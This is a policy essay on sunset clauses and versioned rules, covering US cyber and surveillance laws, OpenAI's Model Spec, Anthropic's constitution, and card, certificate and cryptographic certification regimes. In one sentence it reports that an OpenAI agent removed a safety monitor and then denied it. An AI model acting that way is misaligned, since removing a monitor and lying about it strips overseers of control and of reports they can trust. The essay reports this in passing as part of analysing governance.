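The November extension changed none of the act's other provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires* (2025). The February renewal only changed the expiry date in the statute, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*. The act was 18 days from its next expiry when Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) appeared in late November.

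Few people in this dispute want the law to end. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend it through 2035. The White House has also asked for a ten-year extension. But Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that any long renewal include a provision on speech. The sunset has therefore led to a fight over speech, with little discussion of whether rules from 2015 suit attacks that now involve AI.

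The repeated lobbying that critics predict is easy to find in this case. In February 2026 the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said the administration needed "an echo chamber up on the Hill" from industry, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Touts 10-Year Extension of Cybersecurity Law* (2026).

Sunset clauses also create uncertainty. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) warned that short renewals and lapses make it hard for companies to know whether they can rely on the act. A hospital that finds signs of an attack during a lapse has to decide that day whether to warn others without the act's usual protection. Congress can later make the protection retroactive, but that won't help anyone the hospital decided not to warn.

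### Section 702: renewal as a chance for reform

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let US intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American communications companies. A special court approved the programme's procedures for up to a year at a time, and agencies did not need a separate order for each target. The programme also picked up Americans' messages with those foreigners, and the most persistent dispute has been whether the FBI should need a warrant to search for those messages.

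Congress has put a sunset date on the power every time it has renewed it:

| Renewed | New expiry | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | End of 2017 | None of substance |
| January 2018 | End of 2023 | New rules for searches, including limits on the FBI |
| December 2023 | April 2024 | None, a short extension in the annual defence bill |
| April 2024 | April 2026 | Many, both tightening and widening the power |
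| April 2026 | 30 April, then 12 June 2026 | Short extensions |

The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) notes that Congress has generally made changes to the law through renewals. In the 2024 renewal, Congress banned the collection of messages that merely mention a target and required FBI staff to get approval from a supervisor or lawyer before most searches for Americans.

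In the same act, Congress widened the power by letting agencies seek information on international drug trafficking and letting the government demand help from many more kinds of business. Goitein (2026) told Congress that the second change covered a "dizzying range" of companies and organisations. A deadline brings both sides into negotiation, so a civil liberties group that campaigns for a sunset may end up with a broader law.

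The FBI reported 119,383 searches for Americans in 2022 and 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The drop may not be a success for periodic renewal, because the approval rules that Congress wrote into law in 2024 were already FBI procedure. Goitein also warns that the FBI has failed to track all its searches, so the real number may be much higher. The approaching deadline may have encouraged the FBI to reform itself, but these figures cannot show that it did.

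In 2026 the bargaining broke down. Reformers held out for a warrant rule, while the administration wanted an extension without changes. Anger over the appointment of Bill Pulte as acting intelligence director also threatened the votes, according to CBS News' *House to take up last-minute extension of key FISA spy power* (2026). Votes failed in the Senate on 5 June and in the House on 11 June, and Section 702 lapsed the next day.

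Surveillance continued anyway because the transition rules keep existing court approvals in force until they expire. The Brennan Center, which campaigns for limits on surveillance, calculates that collection can continue until 17 March 2027. After that, the government would need an individual court order for most targets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026).

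The administration wants Congress to restore the power before then. Starks (2026) reports in *Don’t put Section 702 spying law renewal in defense bill* that 27 groups objected in November to attaching a renewal that lacks a warrant requirement to the defence bill. As of 18 November, negotiators had not decided whether the bill would include the renewal.

### Sunset clauses in AI laws

Utah provides a more encouraging example. Its Artificial Intelligence Policy Act took effect in May 2024 and was due to expire a year later. The act required businesses to tell people in some situations that they were dealing with generative AI, and created a state office to study the technology. In 2025 the legislature used the deadline to narrow the disclosure duty as well as extend the act to July 2027. Doctors and other licensed professionals, for instance, now have to volunteer the information only in high-risk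 interactions. But the same party controls Utah's governorship and both chambers of its legislature, so a renewal faces fewer obstacles there than in Congress.

Politicians in Washington have proposed expiry dates mainly for measures that would restrain regulators. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, which the Senate removed by 99 votes to 1. Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced that September, would let companies apply for two-year waivers from federal rules, renewable for up to ten years in total. AI has changed so much since 2022 that a ten-year limit is effectively permanent.

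### How long should a rule last?

The right interval depends on how fast the relevant evidence changes and how long a proper review takes, not on the release interval.

The time needed for a review limits how short a sunset period can be. Suppose a legislature limits payments by AI agents to €50, and the fraud figures mean little until the limit has been in force for a year. If the review then takes 17 months, as the one for digital locks did, any sunset period shorter than 29 months would force lawmakers to vote before the review was finished.

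Above that minimum, legislators have to balance the cost of reviews against the harm from outdated rules. Let c be the cost of one review, λ the yearly chance that the rule goes out of date, and w the harm an outdated rule does each year. If λ is small, a term of S years has an average yearly cost of about

c/S + λwS/2.

The second part contains S/2 because a rule that goes out of date does so, on average, about halfway through its term. The total is lowest when

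S = √(2c / λw).

For example, if a review costs €1 million, an outdated rule does €5 million of harm a year and λ is 0.1, the best term is two years. If λ rises to 0.4, the best term is one year. A rule whose subject changes four times as fast therefore needs review only twice as often.

Model releases matter here only because they affect λ, the yearly rate at which the rule becomes outdated. OpenAI and Anthropic together make about 19 flagship releases a year. If each has a one-in-200 chance of making the rule outdated, λ is about 0.1.

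The two calculations can conflict. Here, the best term is two years, but a proper review needs 29 months. Legislators could shorten the review or let a faster body set the details that go out of date fastest. The formula leaves out the harm from accidental lapses, which is a reason to choose a longer term.

### What should happen after a lapse?

When a rule lapses, the result can be no rule at all, a return to an older rule, or a stricter one. The choice among these affects the outcome even if lawmakers always renew on time, because it determines what each side loses by refusing to agree.

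Suppose companies and consumer groups must agree on a new limit for payment agents. On a scale of strictness from 0 (no limit) to 10 (a ban), companies want 2 and consumer groups want 7. Each side will accept any result that is at least as close to what it wants as the result of letting the rule lapse.

| After a lapse | Companies accept | Consumer groups accept | Likely agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
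| No rule (0) | 0 to 4 | Anything | 2 to 4 |
| The current rule continues (5) | 0 to 5 | 5 to 9 | 5 |
| A ban (10) | Anything | 4 to 10 | 4 to 7 |

Both sides want the same things in every row, but the agreement they reach goes from lenient to strict. In the middle row, the sunset clause has no more effect than a review clause. *The pivotal politics of temporary legislation* (2015) stresses that whether informed people expect a renewal matters as much as whether it happens. A company that expects a renewal has little reason to make concessions.

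The American cases fit this pattern fairly well. If an exemption for breaking a digital lock lapses, the ban returns, so copyright owners benefit when nobody acts. If the cybersecurity act lapses, companies lose protection that nearly everyone wants them to have, which gives leverage to a senator with an unrelated demand. If Section 702 lapses, stricter rules replace it, which helps people who want a warrant requirement, but the nine-month transition lets both sides put off a compromise. Jim Himes, a senior Democrat who supports renewal, warned officials that the next Congress would pass "a very different 702", so the length of a transition can also determine who negotiates.

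For AI rules, a stricter fallback would work like the penalty defaults described earlier, giving developers a reason to produce their evidence before the deadline. But companies must also believe the fallback would take effect. If millions of people relied on payment agents, few legislators would let a lapse shut the agents down, and the companies would know it. Legislators would be willing to let a lapse cut the limit from €50 to €20, and that would still be inconvenient enough to make companies negotiate.

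## Can rules be issued in versions, as software is?

Several private bodies already issue rules in versions. The payment-card industry replaced its security standard in stages over three years, and the group that sets rules for web certificates can amend them within two months. OpenAI has published at least eight editions of its Model Spec since May 2024. Versioning lets people see what a rule required on a given date, but it doesn't determine who may change it. Legislators also have to decide which edition a law should cite, since a law tied to one edition will become outdated, but if it always follows the latest edition, the publisher of the rules can change what the law requires.

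### What a versioned rule needs

Suppose a regulator cuts the limit on payments by AI agents from €50 to €20, and a customer then loses €45 to a fraudster. To find out whether the agent's maker broke the rule, a court has to know which edition applied to that agent on that day. The regulator can make this easy by publishing six things:

- a dated text of each edition, which stays available after a new one replaces it
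- a change log that lists every difference from the previous edition
- the reasons for each change
- the date on which the edition takes effect
- a transition period for products already on sale
- a record of which edition governed which model

If the new limit takes effect on 1 September but existing agents have until 1 December to comply, a €45 payment on 10 October is lawful for an agent released in June and unlawful for one released in mid-September. If the June agent were updated without announcement, it would be unclear whether it still counted as the same product. The record therefore has to identify the exact version of the model, not just its name.

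### The editions of OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI keeps the Model Spec, its change log and an archive of editions in a public repository. The table lists seven editions, each with a major model launch close to it in date. There was also an edition in April 2025.

| Edition | Main changes | Nearby launch |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May 2024 | First edition | GPT-4o, 5 days later |
| 12 February 2025 | More freedom to discuss controversial subjects, a full list of reasons for refusing requests | GPT-4.5, 15 days later |
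| 12 September 2025 | Principles for agents, a new top level of authority called "root" | GPT-5, 36 days earlier |
| 27 October 2025 | Guidance on delusions and mania, a section against emotional reliance on the model | GPT-5.1, 16 days later |
| 18 December 2025 | Principles for users aged 13 to 17 | GPT-5.2, 7 days earlier |
| 18 August 2026 | Clearer rules on how the model relates to teenagers, outdated guidance removed | GPT-6 Astra, about two weeks later |
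| 29 October 2026 | Reorganised around five values, most style guidance removed | GPT-6.2, just under three weeks later |

Eight editions in 904 days is one about every 129 days, while OpenAI launched a flagship model about every 35 days in the first half of 2026. The two schedules are only loosely connected. Between December 2025 and August 2026, OpenAI launched four flagships, but its release notes list no new edition.

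That gap isn't necessarily a fault, since most of the Spec deals with lasting questions, such as when a model should refuse a request. But a new kind of product can raise questions the Spec doesn't yet cover. OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on websites, in July 2025 and added principles for agents to the Spec eight weeks later.

The October 2026 edition was the largest rewrite in some time. OpenAI now groups its guidance under care, honesty and openness, support for people's own choices, limiting harm, and faithfulness to what people intend. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI also changed some default behaviours and added guidance on how a model should use past conversations and memories. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need to exercise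 judgement in situations their instructions do not cover.

A public archive lets outsiders check such a summary against the text. Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs about AI, compared the October edition with its predecessor line by line in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. He found the two similar in substance and most of the small edits improvements, but he also found two changes that a reader of the announcement could easily have missed.

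One change concerned side effects. The Spec tells models to limit and disclose the unintended results of their actions, such as deleting files they were not asked to touch. OpenAI moved this principle from root level, where nobody can override it, to user level, where a user can override it with an explicit instruction. OpenAI recorded the move in the change log. Mowshowitz disliked the move, though he relayed an assessment by Anthropic's model Claude Opus that it made no practical difference, given what users could already do.

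OpenAI also removed sections headed "Love humanity" and "Be curious", which it counted as style guidance. Mowshowitz objected that loving humanity "is not a 'style'".

### Who edits the Spec, and how models depart from it

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes how the company revises the document. Anyone at the company can propose an edit or comment on one, and dozens of employees have written parts of the text. A group from several departments approves the final version. Most edits respond to public complaints, problems staff find in testing, changes in safety policy, or new capabilities and products.

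OpenAI usually writes the Spec to describe how it wants models to behave zero to three months ahead, so the current model may not follow all of a new edition on the day it appears. OpenAI says models may also depart from the Spec because training can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with it, because training cannot cover every situation, and because a model that gives the right answers in training may do so for the wrong reasons and behave differently elsewhere. In October 2026 OpenAI repeated that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). A week earlier it had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

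It makes sense for a company that uses the document to guide training to write it slightly ahead of how its models currently behave. This is awkward for everyone else, because the editions have publication dates but no dates by which a model must comply. A parent who finds ChatGPT breaking one of the principles for teenagers can't tell whether the model is faulty or isn't expected to follow that principle yet.

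Testing has the same problem. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents OpenAI's test scenarios for measuring how well models follow the Spec. Newer models score better. OpenAI believes most of the improvement is real but acknowledges that a small part comes from measuring older models against more recent policies. If OpenAI published which edition of the Spec it had trained each model to follow, testers could report two scores per model, one for that edition and one for the current edition.

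### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic published its first constitution for Claude, a list of 58 principles in about 1,200 words, in May 2023. It drew the principles from sources including the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. By late 2025 the company had released several generations of Claude, from Claude 2 to Claude Opus 4.5, without publishing a new edition. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025), outsiders did not know which text Anthropic was using for its current models, and the company had not publicly committed to sharing updates.

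The replacement, a long document that explains Anthropic's reasoning to Claude, appeared on 21 January 2026, fifteen days before Claude Opus 4.6. Fortune (2026) quoted the company as wanting models to apply broad principles in new situations instead of mechanically following specific rules. The Decoder reported that Anthropic had consulted outside experts in law, philosophy, theology and psychology, as well as earlier Claude models, and regards the text as a work in progress.

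Anthropic describes *Claude's Constitution* as the "final authority" on its vision for Claude and promises to be open about departures from it, for example in the system cards that accompany new models. The document covers "mainline, general-access" models, and Anthropic says some specialised models don't fully fit it. It is therefore unclear how much of the constitution applies to a restricted model such as Claude Mythos.

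A text built on broad principles is also harder to version. University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* presents an argument that the constitution consists mostly of broad standards rather than clear rules, and that this choice affects much more than drafting style. One effect is that a change log may not show when the interpretation of a standard changes. If OpenAI makes a rule optional, readers can find the edit by comparing two editions. But Anthropic could change its mind about what "honest" requires when a dying patient asks about their chances, and train the next model differently without changing the text. Developers that use standards therefore need to publish their interpretations as well as each edition.

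In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute found no detailed specification from Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI or three leading Chinese developers. More companies have since begun publishing specifications, including Microsoft in September 2026. But there is still little independent guidance on how to write one, according to Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*.

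### The 2025 public-input study

OpenAI has tried to involve the public in the editing process. It had run pilots with about 1,000 people by February 2025, when its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) reported that early insights from the pilots had led to some changes. Its *Collective alignment* (2025), published that August, gives a full account of a similar study.

OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. They had to read English but could write in their own language. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people disagree about how a model should behave, and was not asked to read the Spec. For each prompt, they ranked four possible responses, explained their ranking, and scored and wrote criteria for a good answer.

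To compare these views with the Spec, OpenAI gave its text to a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, and had the model rank the same responses. OpenAI found that people agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

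That 80% is hard to interpret. If OpenAI counted agreement over pairs of responses, two random rankings would agree half the time. The ranking model had also learned from human preference data, as OpenAI acknowledges, so it might have agreed with people fairly often even without the Spec. Running the same model without the Spec would show how much the Spec contributed.

OpenAI turned the largest disagreements into proposed edits in two ways. In one, a model suggested changes to the Spec and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model then checked whether people's written explanations supported them. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, for example that people would want a model to respond to an indirect hint of suicidal intent. However, the second method would not work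 with millions of participants, because no researcher could read that many responses.

The proposals then went through internal review, where OpenAI's staff decided what to do with them:

- They adopted some. The September 2025 edition, published 16 days after the study, included clearer wording on when a model should keep its instructions confidential and several other edits based on public input.
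- They deferred others to work already planned.
- They rejected others on grounds of principle or feasibility.

OpenAI distinguished clarifications, where participants wanted what the Spec already intended, from changes of principle, where they wanted something else. It said it was less likely to adopt changes to rules that ranked higher in the Spec's order of authority. It also had reason to be cautious about some of the disagreements because participants had judged each response separately. They could approve of an erotic story without having to think about children's safety, or of one tailored political message without having to consider a million of them.

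These are good reasons not to copy the participants' preferences straight into the rules, and equally good reasons to let participants deliberate, since an assembly could have heard about those risks and weighed them. The study instead gathered individual reactions, and the company weighed the risks itself.

The study did fairly well on participation for a first attempt, with people from many countries and a public dataset that others can reanalyse. The process was much weaker because OpenAI chose the prompts, built the ranking model, drafted the edits, and decided which to accept. It did not show participants the final proposals, so it could not be sure the proposals reflected what participants had meant. During internal review, it could also consult what the Spec was intended to mean, which only the company could supply. OpenAI acknowledged that a process with many automated parts may not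 offer enough legitimacy.

A participant who lost the argument over political content thus has little reason besides trust in OpenAI to accept the outcome. The company could give them a better reason without giving up control of the whole document. It could publish a reply to every rejected proposal, ask participants whether the adopted wording captured their view, or let an outside panel decide what a disputed passage means. The panel would matter most, because a company that can reinterpret a rule whenever it likes has little need to amend it.

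### Payment cards: a long overlap

Businesses that handle card payments follow a security standard called PCI DSS. A council founded by five card companies, including Visa and Mastercard, publishes the standard, and the card companies and banks enforce it through contracts. The move from version 3.2.1 to version 4.0 shows how to change demanding rules without surprising the businesses that follow them.

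| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 31 March 2022 | Version 4.0 published, and businesses could use either version |
| 31 March 2024 | Version 3.2.1 retired |
| 31 March 2025 | Delayed requirements in version 4.0 became compulsory |

Version 4.0 contained 64 new requirements. Thirteen applied as soon as a business switched to it, and the other 51 remained recommendations until 2025. One of the delayed requirements raised the minimum length of many passwords from 7 characters to 12. A hotel chain that needed new software to comply had three years to buy it.

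Before publishing version 4.0, the council collected more than 6,000 comments from over 200 organisations. It also published a summary that labelled each change as an evolving requirement, clarification or guidance, or structure or format. Each assessment report names the version the assessor used, so anyone investigating a data breach knows which rules the business claimed to meet. Cardholders, whose money thieves steal, had no formal part in the consultation.

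AI developers could copy the labels and records, but not the timetable. OpenAI kept GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT for 174 days, so a two-year overlap would last about four times as long as such a model. A new edition could instead apply to every model released after a certain date, leaving older models under the old edition until their developers withdraw them. That would work well while developers withdraw models quickly, but it would give them a reason to present a new model as an update to an old one. The regulator would need to define how much change makes a model new.

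### Web certificates: change by ballot

A web certificate is a file that lets a browser check that it has reached, say, a bank's real website. The CA/Browser Forum sets the rules for issuing these certificates. Its voting members are certificate issuers and makers of browsers and operating systems, such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla. A change needs two-thirds of the votes cast by issuers and more than half of those cast by browser makers.

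A ballot needs at least a week of discussion and a week of voting, followed by a 30-day review of patent claims. The forum can change a rule in about six weeks once somebody has a draft. Each edition of its main requirements lists the ballots that made earlier changes, with their adoption and effective dates. A separate table gives the dates by which issuers must comply with particular requirements.

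In April 2025 the forum voted to shorten the life of certificates, because a stolen or mistaken certificate does less damage if it expires soon. The change has several stages:

| Certificates issued from | Maximum life |
|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days |
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days |

The schedule gives website owners almost four years to automate a job that many used to do by hand once a year. Discussion also changed the timetable. Apple's first draft, in October 2024, would have cut the maximum to 45 days by 2027.

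Twenty-five issuers and four browser makers voted for the final version, five issuers abstained, and nobody voted against it. Website owners, who have to install the certificates, had no vote and had to rely on issuers to speak for them.

An earlier dispute shows how much the vote reflects power outside the forum. In 2019 Google proposed cutting the maximum certificate lifetime from 825 days to 398. The browser makers that voted supported the proposal, but it failed because most issuers opposed it. A few months later Apple announced that its Safari browser would reject new certificates lasting longer than 398 days. Other browser makers followed, and issuers had to comply because customers wouldn't buy certificates that browsers reject. The forum then changed its written rules to match.

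Something similar could happen to a joint specification for AI models. Suppose developers, users' groups and academics voted on each edition, but a few developers controlled the models that everyone uses. Those few could ignore a vote they lost, and the specification would end up being changed to match their products. Voting limits a group's powerful members only if they can't get what they want without winning the vote.

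### When a law cites a text that keeps changing

A legislature can give a private standard legal force by citing it. The citation can be a fixed reference, which names one edition, or a moving reference, which covers the standard "as amended". Under a moving reference, the duty changes whenever the publisher issues a new edition.

If a law had required OpenAI's agents to follow the 18 December 2025 edition of the Model Spec, it would have kept users from overriding the rule on side effects, but it would also have preserved guidance that OpenAI removed as outdated in August 2026. If the law had instead required them to follow the latest edition, OpenAI could have changed its own legal duties on 29 October 2026 by publishing a new edition on its website.

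When US federal agencies incorporate an outside document into a regulation, they must use a fixed reference, which covers only the edition that the Office of the Federal Register has approved and not later amendments. Moving to a new edition normally takes another rulemaking. In 2016, for example, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration added the 2010 edition of a standard for protective goggles to its rules, although the publisher had already issued a 2015 edition. However, the agency does not penalise employers who follow a newer edition that protects workers equally well.

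The US Constitution also limits how far legislators can hand lawmaking to private groups. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a majority of coal producers set hours and wages for the rest. Many state courts have rejected laws that adopt whatever edition of a private standard is current, or have read them as adopting the edition that existed when the legislature voted.

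Nevada law uses a moving reference anyway, requiring businesses that accept payment cards to comply with the "current version" of PCI DSS by the date the standard sets. When the delayed requirements took effect in March 2025, Nevada shops' legal duties changed without a vote in the state legislature. The change was probably sensible, since thieves had become better at guessing short passwords. But shopkeepers who disagreed could not hold any elected representative responsible for the details.

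Each citation of a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal also names a particular edition. When a new edition appears, the Commission has to assess and cite that too, often setting a date after which the old one no longer counts. Until the Commission cites the new edition, a company that follows it may have to prove compliance in another way, even if the new edition is safer. EU case law has limited delegation since *Meroni* (1958), in which the Court of Justice held that an institution cannot hand wide discretion to outside bodies.

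Legislators have ways to reduce the delay without giving up control:

- An agency can publish a new edition as a "direct final rule", which takes effect unless somebody objects within a set period. US agencies use this for uncontroversial changes, and it suits an edition that consists mostly of clarifications.
- A law can accept either the cited edition or any later one that an agency confirms is at least as protective.
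- A law can require the "state of the art" without naming a text. Germany's Constitutional Court accepted a similar phrase for nuclear power in 1978, reasoning that fixed rules might hold back safety. Inspectors and judges then have to decide what the phrase requires.

The EU's Code of Practice takes a more modest course for AI models. According to the Future of Life Institute, companies that sign its safety chapter must report how they intend a model to operate, including its principles, how it ranks conflicting instructions, and the topics it should refuse. The code does not set the principles, so the companies gain little lawmaking power. Each report covers a particular model, so it ties a specification to that model. The report goes to the AI Office, however, so officials may have a record that the public lacks.

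### Which edits need deliberation?

OpenAI now issues an edition about every 129 days, and even a short assembly takes about 180. An assembly can't approve every edition, and it would waste most of its time if it tried. The effort should depend on what an edit changes:

- If it changes the aims of a rule, or who bears a risk, it needs wide deliberation.
- If it changes what people or models must do to serve the same aims, it needs notice, a chance to comment, and published replies.
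- If it only makes the existing meaning clearer, the editor can publish it at once with an entry in the change log.

Applied to edits described above, the rule gives these results:

| Edit | What it changes | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Model Spec, August 2026: removes guidance that newer models do not need | Wording only | Change log |
| PCI DSS 4.0: passwords go from 7 to 12 characters | A requirement | Notice and comment |
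| Model Spec, October 2026: users may override the rule on side effects | A requirement | Notice and comment |
| Model Spec, December 2025: principles for teenagers | Aims and requirements | Interim edition, then deliberation |
| Model Spec, October 2026: removes "Love humanity" | Arguably an aim | Deliberation, or at least comment |

The rule is easy to apply to the first three rows. The row on teenagers is harder, because the December edition encourages models to involve parents or other trusted adults when a teenager is at risk. If the parents are the danger, involving them is a choice about whom to protect. OpenAI had good reason not to wait a year before adding safeguards, so the edit could have taken effect as an interim default while an assembly considered it. Postponing comments to the next edition, as Europe's standards bodies have allowed, is acceptable only if that edition is published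 soon and addresses them.

The last row shows the main weakness, which is that whoever edits the text also labels the edits, and "clarification" is the label that saves them the most trouble. They can mislabel an edit without being dishonest. The payment-card council described version 4.0.1, published in June 2024, as a limited revision that neither added nor removed requirements. But version 4.0 gave businesses a month to install critical and high-security software updates, and version 4.0.1 applied that deadline only to critical ones. The council was restoring the older wording, which many businesses welcomed, but the change affected how long some flaws could stay open.

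American agencies face the same temptation, because they may issue "interpretive" rules without notice and comment. These rules can shift a lot of money without changing a regulation's text. In 2010 the Labor Department reversed its reading of a regulation without consulting anyone, and concluded that typical mortgage-loan officers were entitled to overtime pay. It had told the industry the opposite four years earlier. The Supreme Court upheld the procedure in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015).

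A better test is for the editor to apply the old and new texts to the same cases, however the edit is labeled. If any case comes out differently, the edit is more than a clarification. OpenAI already has most of the tools for this. It could run its ranking model on the test prompts twice, once with each edition, and publish every case where the preferred response changed.

This test would catch common changes but could miss rare ones. If an edit affects a share r of conversations, the chance that n randomly chosen test cases all miss it is

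(1 − r)ⁿ.

A set of 500 test cases would miss an edit that affects one conversation in 1,000 about 61% of the time, and a set of 3,000 would miss it about 5% of the time. Some of the most important rules, such as those on suicide or weapons, apply to few conversations, so the editor should add test cases related to the edited passage. The ranking model can also misread either text, and OpenAI found that its results depend on which model does the ranking. People outside the company should therefore be able to challenge a label. An independent panel could have 30 days to reclassify an edit. The edit would remain in force unless the panel found that it might cause irreversible harm.

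Small edits can also add up to a change of aims that isn't visible in any single edit. A limit might go from "never" to "almost never" to "rarely" over three editions, each with a plausible explanation. An editor who compared each edition only with the one before would miss the drift. Once a year, the editor should compare the current text with the last edition that an assembly approved, and send it back to an assembly if the aims no longer match.

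## What happens when each software update has to be certified?

When a regulator must certify every version of a product, users often have to choose between a certified version with known flaws and a newer one that fixes them but has no certificate. US government agencies have faced this choice with encryption software, because a maker can write a patch in a day but certification takes months. Car regulators in Europe avoid the problem by certifying how a manufacturer handles updates. In the US, carmakers can release updates without prior approval, and regulators investigate later. AI models change too often, and in ways too hard to test, for anyone to certify each version fully, but parts of all three systems would work for them.

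### Why a security patch can cancel a certificate

A cryptographic module is the part of a product that encrypts data, checks digital signatures and creates keys. It can be a chip in a hard drive or a few files of code in a phone. US federal agencies that encrypt sensitive data must use modules that meet a standard called FIPS 140. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and Canada's cybersecurity agency jointly check the modules through the Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP).

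NIST's *Modules In Process* describes the stages of certification. An accredited private laboratory tests the module and sends its evidence to the CMVP. Reviewers look for obvious gaps, then examine the whole submission and return comments. The laboratory answers them, running more tests if necessary, and the CMVP issues a certificate after a final check.

The certificate covers only the version that the laboratory tested, so it no longer applies if the maker changes the code to close a security hole. *The Brown M&M's of NIST 800-53* (Vaughan, 2024) quotes NIST's position that unvalidated cryptography provides "no protection", which means officials must treat the data as unencrypted. Under that rule, the repaired module counts as no protection, even though the module with the known hole still counts as protection until NIST revokes its certificate.

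NIST's *Modules In Process List* (2026) listed 183 modules on 23 November. Of the 174 it gave details for, 105 were with CMVP staff and 65 were with the laboratories, so government reviewers account for only part of the delay. Of the 71 modules under full review, the earliest had entered that stage on 30 July. Four storage drives had waited 11 to 15 months for a review to start, but all four came from one manufacturer, and NIST does not start a review until the laboratory has paid a fee.

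SafeLogic, which sells cryptographic software, submitted a module for certification on 19 May 2026, after a laboratory finished testing it. In *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*, Archer (2026) expected a certificate before the end of the year. On 23 November, the module was still in the comment stage, 188 days after submission, which is already longer than GPT-5.5 lasted in ChatGPT.

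Software makers keep developing their products while they wait for certification. Geomys, which maintains the cryptographic module for the programming language Go, shipped version 1.26.0 in early 2026 while version 1.0.0 was still under review.

### Attempts to shorten the queue

By February 2024, only 19 modules had completed validation under FIPS 140-3, the current edition of the standard, according to Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue* (2024). The CMVP responded by offering interim certificates for modules that makers had submitted before 2024. atsec's *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation* (2024) explains that reviewers checked these modules less rigorously and that the certificates lasted two years instead of five.

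Testing laboratories disagree about how much this helped. atsec described the queue as "much improved" by late 2024. Lawlor (2025), from another laboratory, said the measure had not significantly shortened the wait. He counted 236 modules in process in September 2025 and estimated that about 15 people worked on the whole programme. The CMVP was then planning narrower reviews for some modules, such as software at the lowest security level, and hoped to clear the queue by mid-2026. It missed that target, but the daily counts in sec-certs' *FIPS 140 Modules In Process* show that the number in process fell to about 200 in August 2026 and to 183 in November.

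NIST is also trying to automate its validation of cryptographic modules. Celi, Calis and colleagues (2026), in *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, acknowledge that reviewers have struggled to keep pace with the number of modules and faster software releases. They describe a system in which laboratories submit test evidence in a structured format through a standard protocol. So far they have demonstrated it in a laboratory environment, which does not show how much time it will save when a reviewer and a manufacturer disagree about a design.

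A deadline made the backlog matter more. NIST (2022) announced that certificates under the older FIPS 140-2 standard would count only for existing systems after 21 September 2026. The deadline worked like a sunset clause, and it took effect while many replacement modules were still in the queue.

### Certified but vulnerable, or patched but uncertified

SafeLogic's *FedRAMP 20x makes cryptography compliance process easier* describes a company that learns of a critical flaw in a certified cryptographic module. The supplier may issue a patch within a day, but recertifying the patched module could take up to two more years. The company can install the patch and lose its certified status, or keep that status and leave the flaw unpatched. Coggill (2025), in *The role of FIPS 140-3 in the latest FedRAMP guidance*, writes that federal rules used to prevent organisations from applying critical security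 updates.

Both writers work for companies that sell this kind of software and would gain from looser rules. But FedRAMP, the federal programme that assesses cloud services for government use, reached a similar conclusion. Its policy lets a cloud company follow either the validated versions of a module or an "update stream" of patched ones. If the company can't have both a certificate and software free of known vulnerabilities, FedRAMP generally prefers the patched version.

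The permission has limits. According to SafeLogic's *FedRAMP and FIPS 140 compliance*, companies must keep evidence that new major versions were submitted to the CMVP within six months of release. A note dated 5 October in FedRAMP's *Cryptographic Module Use* (2026) states that an update stream does not cover new encryption algorithms. A company can therefore repair an approved function at once but must wait for validation before adding a new one.

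Bouncy Castle (2025), which makes a widely used encryption library, began offering patched versions of its validated modules after the policy changed.

Patches can also do harm, which is the case for reviewing them first. In 2006 a developer working on Debian, a version of Linux, removed code from its encryption software because the code was triggering warnings. The change left so little randomness in new keys that attackers could try every possible one, and Debian did not announce the problem until 2008.

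By a rough calculation, patching before the review is still safer. Suppose a known hole gives attackers a 2% chance of breaking in each month, or about 11% over a six-month review. If one patch in twenty opened an equally dangerous hole, installing the patch immediately would cut the risk to about 0.6%. The advantage would disappear only if nearly every patch introduced a flaw as bad as the one it removed. Attackers also find it easier to use a hole that a security notice has just described than one nobody knows about.

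### Voting machines and the "de minimis" route

The US Election Assistance Commission (EAC) certifies voting systems that accredited laboratories have tested against its guidelines. The EAC's *Certified Voting Systems* (2026) notes that states choose whether to take part, though some require federal certification by law. The full programme began in January 2007. The first system completed it in February 2009 after 17 months of evaluation, according to Route Fifty's *EAC certifies first voting system under voluntary guidelines testing program* (2009).

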